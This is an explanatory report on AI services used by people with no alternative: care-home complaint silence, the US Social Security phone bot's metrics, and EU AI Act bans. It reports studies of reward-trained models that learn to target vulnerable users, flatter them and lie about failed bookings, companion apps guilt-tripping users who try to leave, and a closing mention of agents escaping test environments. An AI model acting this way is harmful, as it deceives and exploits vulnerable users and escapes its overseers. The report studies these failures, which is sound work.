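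|---|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Captive | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Captive, with a safe and easy way to report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Previously free, after their alternative closes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

A provider who read only the complaints would think captive users were served eight times better than free users. A better reporting system would narrow the gap but not close it, because people can't report failures they don't notice. Even if captive users reported every failure they noticed, their reporting rate would be only 5%.

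The last row shows what might happen when a hospital replaces its interpreters with software and patients become afraid of losing the software too. Complaints fall by four fifths although the failure rate is still 10%. That rate could then rise to 50% before complaints returned to their old level.

A reporting chance of 0.1 is probably too low for serious harm, since 56% of witnesses in the Atlanta survey reported the abuse they saw. People may report smaller failures less often. One Connecticut resident, whose special socks kept disappearing in the laundry despite her protests, said such things happen so often that "you give up".

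Managers do mistake silence for satisfaction. At least 15 residents of the Florida home were afraid to voice concerns, but its administrator reported being unaware of this and told the inspector, "my door is always open". An agency that judges its phone software by the number of complaints can make the same mistake, as can a developer who trains a model on users' approval ratings.

### Which causes of silence apply to software

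Nursing home residents mainly fear personal revenge, but users of a commercial app have little reason to, because the people who could fix a misread label don't know them or bring their meals. Reporting an app also doesn't obviously threaten anyone's job, whereas some Connecticut nursing home residents stayed silent because they didn't want to get staff into trouble. Complaints about people can have unexpected consequences. A patient interviewed for *PReSaFe*, a study of why hospital patients do or don't give feedback on safety, complained about a painful epidural, and the nurse responsible lost her job. The ward sister, who used to get a lift to work with that nurse, then treated the patient badly on later visits.

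Users might feel the same concern for a humanlike product at fault as they would for a person. Someone who thinks of a companion doll as her grandchild may be reluctant to tell the welfare centre that it gave her the wrong medication reminder.

Fear of losing the service applies more directly to people who rely on AI. In *Experiences of and responses to disrespectful maternity care and abuse during childbirth*, women in Tanzania worried that complaining to the government could lead it to close their hospital. *Choice on the menu in residential aged care* describes a similar worry among older Australians that too many complaints might lead management to close their home. A benefits claimant could fear that complaining about the agency's software will delay the claim. An older person with a robot on loan from the state might worry that a technician will take it away for good.

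For users of a label-reading app, this fear may be reasonable. If enough people report misread medicine labels, the company could block medicine labels altogether. A blind person who is better off with an imperfect app than with none would then have a good reason not to report its errors.

Gratitude may also keep people quiet, especially when a service is free. One Tanzanian man said "you need to say thank you" because the hospital provides drugs. A person whose city gave her a companion robot might feel the same way, though this is a guess.

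People probably blame themselves more when software fails them than when a carer does, because they supplied the photo or the question. Blind people interviewed about image descriptions often blamed their own photo first. A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot may decide that she described her symptoms badly, and she may be partly right. But the people running a service that depends on clear descriptions still need to know when users can't give them.

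Some people who want to report an error can't. A screen reader may not be able to find an unlabelled button, and a patient who reads only Somali can't fill in an English form. An error is also hard to document afterwards if the app doesn't keep the conversation, as with Be My AI.

People also stop reporting when they think nobody will act. In the Atlanta study, residents repeatedly told interviewers that reporting mistreatment "won't do any good". UConn Today's *They Will Come at Me* quotes Caspi describing many residents' experience as "learned helplessness", or giving up after repeated failures to change anything. Some blind users doubt that reporting an app's errors achieves anything, and an automatic thank-you message is unlikely to change their minds.

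There is very little evidence on how much each of these causes matters for AI. In the grocery experiment, blind and low-vision people noticed about half of an app's errors. The interviews with blind users explain why some don't report errors, but don't measure how many noticed errors go unreported. For older people who use AI companions and rural patients who use chatbots, there seem to be no estimates of how many errors they notice or how many of those they report.

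Researchers could measure the effect of fear by repeating the grocery experiment with a report button. They would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that the developer might withdraw the app if it received too many reports. If that half noticed as many errors as the other half but reported fewer, fear of losing the app would be the cause.

### Remedies in care homes and their counterparts for AI

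Every US state must have an ombudsman programme for long-term care. The ombudsmen Caspi interviewed visit homes often, talk to residents in private, explain their rights, and look for other residents with the same problem so that nobody has to complain alone. But the ombudsmen need a resident's consent to pursue a complaint, and frightened residents often refuse. Winning enough trust can take from hours to years.

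Ombudsmen also have to be independent. In *We stay silent and keep it in our hearts*, a study of complaints in Malawi's health system, patients didn't trust ombudsmen who also worked as health care providers in the same facilities. A complaints team inside an AI company could face similar distrust. An association of blind people would be a better place to report errors, and it could send the company 20 similar reports without naming anyone.

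Such an association would have an advantage over care home ombudsmen, who often struggle to prove what happened in a private room. It could photograph the same kind of label itself and see whether the app misreads it, without needing the first user's name or, in many cases, her consent. This kind of test works less well when the error depends on private details, as with a benefits claim.

US nursing home residents can complain anonymously to the state agency that licenses their home, but the agency can investigate better if they give details, and those details can identify them. One Connecticut resident who headed his home's residents' council said staff can usually work out who complained about a particular incident. An app that accepts anonymous reports has a similar problem, because a photo of a medicine box may show the patient's name. The app should let users remove personal details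 without having to see them.

Relatives and staff can complain on a resident's behalf, but they may be afraid too. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that Caspi found many nurse aides who worried about losing their jobs or preferred shifts if they raised problems. A nurse who notices mistakes in her hospital's translation software could have similar worries, particularly if her managers chose the software.

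Replying to complaints can ease people's doubt that anyone reads them. US nursing homes must have a grievance official and give any resident who files a grievance a written summary of the investigation and any action taken. An AI company could tell a user who reports an error whether it has reproduced the error, whether it has fixed it, and what to do in the meantime.

It is unclear how well these measures work. The elder abuse guide describes them without testing them, and the success stories in Caspi's project come from the ombudsmen. According to UConn Today, Connecticut is the only state that requires nursing homes to train staff every year on fear of retaliation. Researchers could compare residents' fear there with fear in similar states, ideally using interviewers whom the homes had no part in choosing.

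Counting complaints would be a poor way to test a remedy, because people who are less afraid should complain more. In the table, a safe and easy way to report raises captive users' complaint rate from 0.5% to 2.5%, so a manager whose bonus depended on keeping complaints low would want to remove the reporting channel. The New Jersey Long-Term Care Ombudsman's *Beacon Newsletter* (2026) says the office has seen a spike in reports of retaliation. Retaliation may have increased, or residents may have become more willing to report it.

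Inspections can find failures that no one has complained about. State inspectors arrive at nursing homes unannounced, but routine inspections fall within a predictable period, so managers can bring in extra staff around that time. Inspectors also miss things when they rely on what residents tell them. *Silenced* (Caspi, 2024) summarises 42 investigations in Illinois. In one, an aide had hurt a woman with quadriplegia while turning her in bed, and the woman was reluctant to tell the inspector because that aide was sometimes the only one on the unit. Inspectors can avoid this problem by checking some things directly, for example by timing how long staff take to answer a call bell.

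The closest counterpart for AI is to pay people from the affected group to test the system through ordinary accounts, without telling the company when. Blind testers could photograph 200 medicine boxes at home while someone else recorded what each label said. If the app misread 10% of them, the testers would have about 20 errors, enough to estimate the true rate at between roughly 7% and 15%. The captive users in the table would make one complaint over the same number of readings. The testers could report errors without risking anything, and the recorded labels would reveal the ones they didn't notice.

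Testers recruited through associations and mailing lists would probably take better photos than many other users, so the test could underestimate the error rate. The organisers should also recruit people who live alone and have little experience with such apps, perhaps through eye clinics or home care services.

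## The Social Security phone agent

In 2025, US Senate staff and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, each tested the Social Security Administration's helpline by calling it without warning. The agency pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to about 74 million people. Since April 2025, an AI phone agent, or bot, has been the first to answer calls to its national number. Callers didn't choose the bot, just as patients don't choose a hospital's translation tool, and no other organisation can pay their benefits.

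### From shelved test to national launch

The Social Security Administration tested a phone bot under President Biden but did not release it. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then its chief information officer, says in KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* that her team wanted to clean up the policy data behind the answers first. The Trump administration put a bot on the national number in April 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), four senators complained that the bot had reportedly received only limited pilot testing and that the agency planned to extend it to 1,200 field offices by August. In July the agency said the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls, but that figure probably includes calls handled by older automated services.

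The bot is simpler than a modern chatbot. An agency spokesman said it matches callers' words to frequently asked questions and doesn't write the answers itself, according to Government Executive's *Senate Democrats want more information on SSA's use of AI* (2025). *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports 74 such questions. The bot is unlikely to invent a rule, but it can read out a correct answer to a question the caller didn't ask. Other automated services on the line let callers check a claim's status, confirm their benefits or order a replacement Medicare card at any hour.

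To reach a person, callers say "agent" during office hours. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call them back and keeps their place in the queue. It tries three times. If staff don't get to a callback by the end of the day, the system cancels it, and the caller has to start again.

### Callers with complicated questions

John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The bot kept giving him stock answers to general questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only when the bot seemed to malfunction.

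AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 test calls. On some, the bot couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others, it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a safety-net benefit with different rules. When a client of a Philadelphia legal aid group asked whether the agency had processed her request to reconsider an overpayment, the bot told her about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. She could tell that this answer was wrong, but a caller who hears the rules for the wrong benefit may not notice. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at the group, said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch but still cut some clients off after giving an unhelpful answer.

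*In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, by Savin, Freitag and Borus, gives the fullest account of difficult cases. Between July and September 2025, they interviewed 52 benefits specialists at 32 organisations that represented more than 8,000 disability claimants. All the specialists reported problems with the new phone system. Many had learned to repeat a keyword until the bot put them through to a person, and one said it had become easy to reach a human, but the staff they reached often couldn't help. Staff on the national number told them to ring the local field office, but calls to the field office could go to a different office whose staff couldn't see the whole file.

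These specialists mostly call about cases that have already gone wrong, so they see few of the simple requests that the bot might resolve. They also know the system far better than most claimants, who may struggle more with the same kind of case. Since the interviews, the agency has changed its software so that staff at any field office should be able to see and edit every claim, though some of the specialists say problems persist.

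For people in remote places, the alternative to phoning can be a very expensive trip to a field office. Dolores Taylor, 84, lives in a coastal town in Alaska, a flight or a six-hour ferry trip from the field office in Anchorage. In 2025 she needed to give the agency new bank details because her old account had closed and her payments had stopped. She repeatedly called the local and national numbers but reached no one, the callback she requested never came, and the website locked her out. A US senator's office eventually resolved the problem, but it could not do the same for millions of people.

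### What "average speed of answer" counts

In May 2026, the agency announced that average hold times had fallen from 42 minutes in fiscal 2024 to under seven in April 2026, as NTD's *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes* (2026) reports. This figure is the average speed of answer, which measures how long callers spend actively on hold before they speak to staff. It counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes, and it excludes people who give up or get a busy message. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, callers received no service on about 25 million of the 94 million calls.

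According to the audit, callers who stayed on the line in September 2025 waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited 62. About 72% of the callers staff served that year had chosen a callback. If the share was the same in September, the average wait to speak to someone was about 50 minutes, compared with the official figure of seven minutes.

Waiting for a callback is much less unpleasant than listening to hold music for an hour, and it doesn't use up the minutes on a prepaid phone. The agency can reasonably report the two waits separately, but it stopped regularly publishing callback times in mid-2025. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress that wait-time figures were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. They might, but someone who has to call anyway can use the figures to choose a better time.

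The 42-minute baseline also makes the improvement look larger, because it was the average for November 2023, the worst month of that fiscal year. The average wait fell to 12 minutes by September 2024, then rose to 30 in January 2025 after a new law changed the benefits of more than three million people. Most of the drop from 42 to seven therefore happened before the bot's launch, although the wait rose again in between. The agency also introduced callbacks in 2024 and counts them as zero wait, which may explain some of the drop.

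The critics' figures have problems too. In April 2026, a group of Democratic members of Congress claimed in the Social Security War Room's *Saving Social Security* that the real average wait was "over ten times higher" than the agency's figure. The claim rests on 51 calls that Senate staff made over six days in June 2025. According to the War Room's log, a person answered 19 of them after an average of 102 minutes, 8.5 times the 12 minutes the agency was then advertising. A person answered all six 9 a.m. calls, after about an hour, but none of the 22 made from 2 p.m. onwards. The calls were spread evenly over the day, so they show how bad the afternoons were but not the average wait for all callers, and they were ten months old by April 2026.

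### More staff on the phones

In *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, Romig and O’Connor (2026), writing for the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, credit staff with much of the reduction in waits. The agency lost about 7,500 employees, 13% of its workforce, in the year to January 2026. But in July 2025 it began moving about 1,000 field office staff to the national number, which increased the number of people answering calls by a quarter. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The bot had been in use since April, so it is unlikely to explain the sudden drop.

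Moving staff causes problems that the phone figures don't capture. On days when field office employees answer the national number, they don't do their usual work, which includes the complicated cases that people call about. Staff who moved from other jobs reportedly got only three hours of training before taking calls, according to a March 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

Even so, the agency's own data, which compare the first seven months of two fiscal years, suggest that more people are getting through.

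| | October 2023 to April 2024 | October 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer, national number | 34.0 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| Answer rate, national number | 54.7% | 75% |
| National number callers served by staff | 16.3 million | 22.9 million |
| National number callers served by automation | 6.7 million | 13.2 million |
| Field office callers served by staff | 14.7 million | 11.8 million |
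| Field office callers served by automation | 0 | 5.7 million |

According to these Social Security Administration figures, staff served 12% more callers across both kinds of line, even though fewer people spoke to staff at a field office. Automation probably helped. If everyone it served on the national number had asked for a person instead, staff there would have had 58% more calls to take. Software is also better for someone who wants a replacement Medicare card at ten at night, when the offices are closed.

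The improvement continued through 2026. The average speed of answer was 0.6 minutes in July and 5.6 minutes for the fiscal year that ended in September, according to the Social Security Administration (2026). Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports that automation was handling 40% of calls and that nobody had received a busy signal for six months. The July figure and the higher answer rate together make a real improvement very likely, although callers may have waited longer than 0.6 minutes on average if the agency still counts callbacks as zero. In Alaska, field offices nearly doubled their answer rate and the agency sent mobile teams to remote areas, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026). Someone in Dolores Taylor's position would now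 have a better chance of reaching a person.

### When a call ends with the bot

Shorter queues for staff don't show what happened to the callers who never joined one. The agency counts a call as handled by automation if the caller got a response or completed a task and didn't go on to a member of staff. That includes a caller who learns her claim's status and hangs up satisfied, and it seems to also include one who asks about an overpayment, hears about railroad pensions and hangs up frustrated. The separate count of calls abandoned in the automated system, 3.8 million from May to September 2025, covers only people who left without a response or a completed task.

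The agency has also miscounted automated calls. Until it corrected its method in April 2025, it counted automated responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked two questions could be counted twice. Its figures show about 3.5 million automated calls a month before the correction and about two million afterwards. The reported 65% rise in callers served during fiscal 2025, which the inspector general repeats, is therefore probably too high. If there had been two million automated calls a month all year, the rise would have been closer to 40%.

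Even an accurate count of calls wouldn't show whether the bot solved callers' problems, and a bad bot can produce a higher count than a good one. Suppose 100 people call and the bot solves 60 of their problems. Of the other 40 people, 30 call again, hear the same answer and hang up. The agency records 130 calls handled by automation, but it would have recorded only 100 if the bot had solved every problem on the first call.

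A satisfaction survey could reveal the difference, but the agency offers its post-call survey only to people who spoke to staff. In fiscal 2025, 87% of those who answered said the first contact had resolved their issue. People who dealt only with the bot can leave feedback on the agency's website, but only if they have internet access. As in nursing homes, failures that users can't easily report barely show up in the figures.

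### Relying on a system one distrusts

There is no good estimate of how many callers distrust the bot, but the complaints and interviews suggest that many do. These callers show that people can be forced to rely on a system without motivated trust. McGing could hear that the bot wasn't answering him, and needing it didn't persuade him that it was good. He stayed on the line because the agency had put it between him and the staff.

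More accurate beliefs about the bot would do little to help someone like him. A caller who knows which 74 questions the bot can answer, and that hers isn't one of them, can use that knowledge only if she can get past the bot. The specialists whom Savin and colleagues interviewed could do this, and one attorney called the bot "pretty manageable" because everyone had learned what to say to avoid it. A claimant without a lawyer may distrust the bot just as much but not know what to say, and people with speech or cognitive disabilities may have trouble getting the bot to recognise the words even if they know them.

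The bot could tell every caller at the start how to reach a person, and accept a key press as well as speech. If too many people then skipped the bot, queues would lengthen, including for those with urgent problems. But callers with simple requests would still have a reason to use the bot if it was faster, and the waits the agency reported in July 2026 were short enough for it to try this. The person who answers must also be able to correct the record or pass the case to someone who can. Otherwise the caller will reach a person and still be told to call another office.

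### Telling a solved problem from an abandoned one

Repeat calls are the easiest sign to measure. The agency could report how many people called again within two weeks of a call that ended with the bot, and how many of them then asked for a person. Some would be calling about something new, so the agency should compare this group with people who first spoke to staff about the same kind of request. Field offices now use the same phone system as the national number, which should make it easier to identify people who call one and then the other.

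The agency could count field office visits to detect people who gave up on the phone and went in person. Fewer visits wouldn't prove success, though, because some people can't travel. The agency would also need to look for missed deadlines, payments that stopped and later resumed, and overpayments that grew after a caller had tried to report a change. People who never applied wouldn't appear even in those records. Savin and colleagues cite an Urban Institute analysis that found a 7% fall in disability applications in 2025. The fall could partly reflect people giving up, but it could also have other causes.

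A randomised trial would separate the bot's effect from these other causes. For a few weeks, the agency could send a random tenth of callers straight to staff and the rest to the bot as usual, then compare repeat calls, office visits and benefits in the two groups over the following six months. It should report results separately for simple and complicated requests, since the bot could easily help with the first and do harm with the second. It should also ring a sample of people whose calls ended with the bot and ask whether they got what they needed.

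## How models trained on user approval come to manipulate vulnerable users

Many chatbots can learn to please users because developers train them partly on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Social Security's phone bot can fail callers, but it can't learn to please them because it can only read out prepared answers. Training on ratings rewards whatever earns approval. Most users usually approve of good answers, but some approve of bad ones.

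### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of training on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users' ratings ran from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more answers like those in the thumbs-up conversations and fewer like those in the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

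They used four settings:

- **Therapy:** users wanted to give in to a problem such as gambling or drinking, and liked being encouraged.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they tried it they had a good time, which could raise their later ratings.
- **Booking:** users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool always failed. They couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.
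- **Politics:** users liked answers that agreed with their opinions.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that a model could exploit. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging addictions, leaving out risks, agreeing with extreme opinions and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, the model praised the plan as clever. Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the first model, also became more harmful.

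Most real people with an addiction probably don't want a therapist to encourage it. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly preferred sound advice. Only 2% still rewarded encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model could read each user's profile, much as a chatbot with a memory feature can draw on earlier conversations. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving everyone else sound advice.

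### Why the reward favours targeting and averages hide it

A small example with invented ratings shows why this happens.

| What the model does | Rating from the vulnerable 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful wishes | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

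A model gets the highest average rating by manipulating only vulnerable users, however few of them there are. It can learn to do this without anyone intending it. A model's answers vary somewhat at random, so it sometimes gives a vulnerable user a slightly more indulgent answer than usual. The user rates that answer highly, and training makes similar answers to similar users more likely. Other users rate the same answer poorly, so training makes it less likely for them. Over many rounds, the model learns to treat the two groups differently.

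The change is hard to detect from the average rating. A developer would see it rise from 7.94 to 8.02 and might take this for a small improvement. Reading 50 conversations at random would not be a reliable check either, since there would be a 36% chance that none involved a vulnerable user.

Standard safety tests can miss the problem because their questions don't include a vulnerable user's profile. Williams and colleagues tested their models for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The model that had learned to target the vulnerable 2% of users scored about the same as before training.

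To target vulnerable users, a model has to be able to tell them apart from other users. In the example, encouragement gains 4 points with a vulnerable user and loses 6 with anyone else, so it produces a net gain on average only when the user is more than 60% likely to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue has to be over 70 times as common among them as among other users for encouragement to be worthwhile. The profiles in the experiment contained very strong clues. A single remark by a real user is usually weaker evidence, but months of conversation contain many such remarks.

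A model can also learn to pick out vulnerable users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In one test, half the users were vulnerable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another, all users opened with the same message, and the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation which of them were vulnerable. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others, so some users were harmed because the model misjudged them.

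Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the manipulation by adding ordinary safety training and by using another AI model to screen out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the manipulation only became harder to spot. In the booking setting, for example, the model trained with screening stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of wanting to book.

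The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each answer, so the experiment shows what training does if some people rate answers that way, but not how common vulnerable users are. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the results don't show how often today's chatbots behave like this.

The booking setting may be the most relevant of the four to captive users. People making bookings could be deceived simply because they couldn't see what the software had done, even if they didn't have the particular character of the vulnerable therapy users. Similarly, a blind person who hears a confident reading of a blurred label can't see that it is a guess, and may well rate it above an honest "I can't read this". Ratings from sensible people can therefore teach a model to deceive them if they can't check its answers.

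### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In training it, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

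The update did well in OpenAI's own tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users seemed to like it. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

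The OpenAI case is good evidence that favourable average scores can hide a serious fault in a real product. It is weaker evidence that ratings caused the fault, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The model also showed no sign of singling out vulnerable people. Its flattery was widespread enough to become obvious within days. If the model had flattered only one user in 50, and those users had enjoyed it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

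OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and be willing to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when users rate the model well. The second promise is probably more useful to vulnerable users, because a sycophancy test can detect that a model targets them only if the test includes people like them.

An experiment with real people provides some evidence that training on approval can teach models to mislead. Williams and colleagues cite this 2024 study by Wen and others, in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince the raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. The raters were judging answers for researchers, so they had much less at stake than someone asking about their own medicine.

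### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Commercial companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a financial reason to hold people's attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what such apps do when someone tries to leave. They first looked at three sets of chatbot conversations and found that people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

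The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers counted the companion's reply as manipulative if it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or refused to let the user go.

Of 200 replies from each app, 118 from PolyBuzz were manipulative, as were 114 from Talkie, 62 from Replika, 53 from Character.AI and 27 from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% averages the other five apps. These replies came after four exchanges, so the apps weren't responding to a long relationship.

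De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The wording of the neutral goodbye differed slightly between the two experiments.

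| The companion's reply | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
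| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. The hint worked largely by making them curious, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to write back. They were not staying because they enjoyed the conversation. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. One person reassured the pleading chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

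The hint is the most worrying tactic because it kept people longest, and although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, they were no more inclined to leave the app or warn others about it. A company that looked only at usage and cancellations would see no reason to remove the hint.

The study doesn't show that training on approval produced these replies. Developers may have asked for them, or the models may have learned them from fiction. The effects are also small in absolute terms, since even the hint added less than a minute and a half. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, though few would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. But an older person who has lived with a companion doll for two years might feel very guilty when it says it waited for her all day.

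### What dependence could add

The participants in these experiments were free to leave and did not need the chatbot. Users with no practical alternative could plausibly be easier to manipulate because they have fewer other sources of information, would lose more by leaving, and may want to believe the system is good.

A friend or doctor can point out that a chatbot's advice was bad, but isolated users have fewer people to do this. Suppose a user rates an honest answer 6 and a manipulative one 9, but would lower the 9 to 1 after learning of the manipulation. If other people expose half of the manipulative answers, those answers average 5 and training favours honesty. If the user has nobody else to ask and never finds out, manipulative answers average 9 and training favours them. Isolation would then leave users exposed to manipulation, and their ratings would train the model to manipulate.

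The booking setting supports part of this argument, since the model learned to lie to users who couldn't see the truth. But those users were simulated, and none of these studies varied how many other sources real people had. The claim that isolated people are easier to manipulate in this way is therefore an inference.

Begging or threatening replies made people much more inclined to quit, which gives companies a reason to avoid such replies. That reason is weaker when users can't leave. Leaving can be painful even when another app is available. De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika users described something like grief when the company removed the app's erotic role-play feature.

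A company also has less to gain from begging users to stay if they can't leave. It might instead press them to buy more or to reveal more about themselves. All participants in the farewell experiments could leave by clicking a button, so what happens when leaving is harder is also inferred.

**A wish to believe.** Motivated trust could make someone dismiss signs of manipulation that a person with other options would act on. Only this one of the three has direct experiments on dependence, but they mostly concern trust in other people and institutions, and their results conflict. The therapy experiment adds little evidence, because the researchers wrote excessive dependence into the vulnerable users' profiles and chose how those users would respond.

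Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning regular users of a companion app to groups. One group would get a phone line to an independent adviser, which adds a source of information. Another would get a simple way to move their chat history to a rival app, which makes leaving easier. If a mild hint at the end of a chat kept either group chatting for less time than users given no extra help, researchers could infer which kind of dependence mattered. To test the wish to believe, they could ask all participants beforehand how much they needed the companion and how far they thought it served their interests.

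### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some forms of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or "a specific social or economic situation". According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a practice is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions:

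- someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- the system exploits a vulnerability that comes from one of the three listed causes
- this has the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour
- the changed behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to

Under the non-binding guidelines that the Commission published in February 2025, a company doesn't have to intend the manipulation, because an effect is enough. The guidelines on the neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(a) recognise that an AI system may pursue a manipulative objective that nobody programmed, as can happen when a model learns manipulation from ratings. The guidelines also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it tried to prevent it. After the 2024 experiment and OpenAI's withdrawn update, a developer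 that trains on users' ratings would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

The harm must be significant, and it must be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Spending eighty extra seconds in a chat would not qualify. An AI companion that made someone emotionally dependent and worsened their mental health over months might, because the guidelines take into account cumulative effects and the person's vulnerability.

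Article 5(1)(b) does not list lacking an alternative as a cause of vulnerability, so whether it protects users who have no alternative depends on why they have none.

Blindness is a disability, so an app could well break the rule if it used a blind person's inability to read a contract to sell them a ruinous subscription. Misreading a medicine label would not break the rule, because the app would be making a mistake rather than exploiting a vulnerability.

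Benefits claimants may well be covered too. The guidelines mention extreme poverty and state that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count.

Older people who live alone are a harder case. Age is on the list, but the guidelines mainly discuss older people whose mental abilities have declined or who struggle with complex technology. They exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. A lonely 80-year-old with a sharp mind might therefore find it hard to show that her vulnerability came from her age.

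Rural patients are probably the least protected. The guidelines say this ban does not cover targeting people by general characteristics such as the size of their city. Targeting patients by their distance from a doctor seems to fall outside it too, unless they are also poor, old or disabled.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the underlying goal of both bans is to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. A court that took this goal seriously might give weight to a lack of alternatives, since people with nobody else to ask are less able to make an informed decision. But the court would still have to connect the vulnerability to one of the three causes. A lack of alternatives is more likely to help prove the other conditions, by helping to explain why the system changed someone's behaviour and why the harm was serious.

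People outside the listed groups may still be protected by Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the victim is. The guidelines name it as a possible remedy for the exploitation of loneliness. It would also suit the simulated therapy users, who were vulnerable because they were gullible. But unlike Article 5(1)(b), it requires proof that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision.

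### Enforcement by late 2026

The bans took effect in February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). National authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system. Many countries were slow to prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in March that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

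The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, found no immediate need to extend the bans. The Commission thought they might already cover the most harmful companion and therapy chatbots and the worst addictive designs, but promised to monitor all of these closely.

No case under Article 5(1)(b) appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission's first known moves under the Act against major AI developers concerned security. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. It was still assessing their replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

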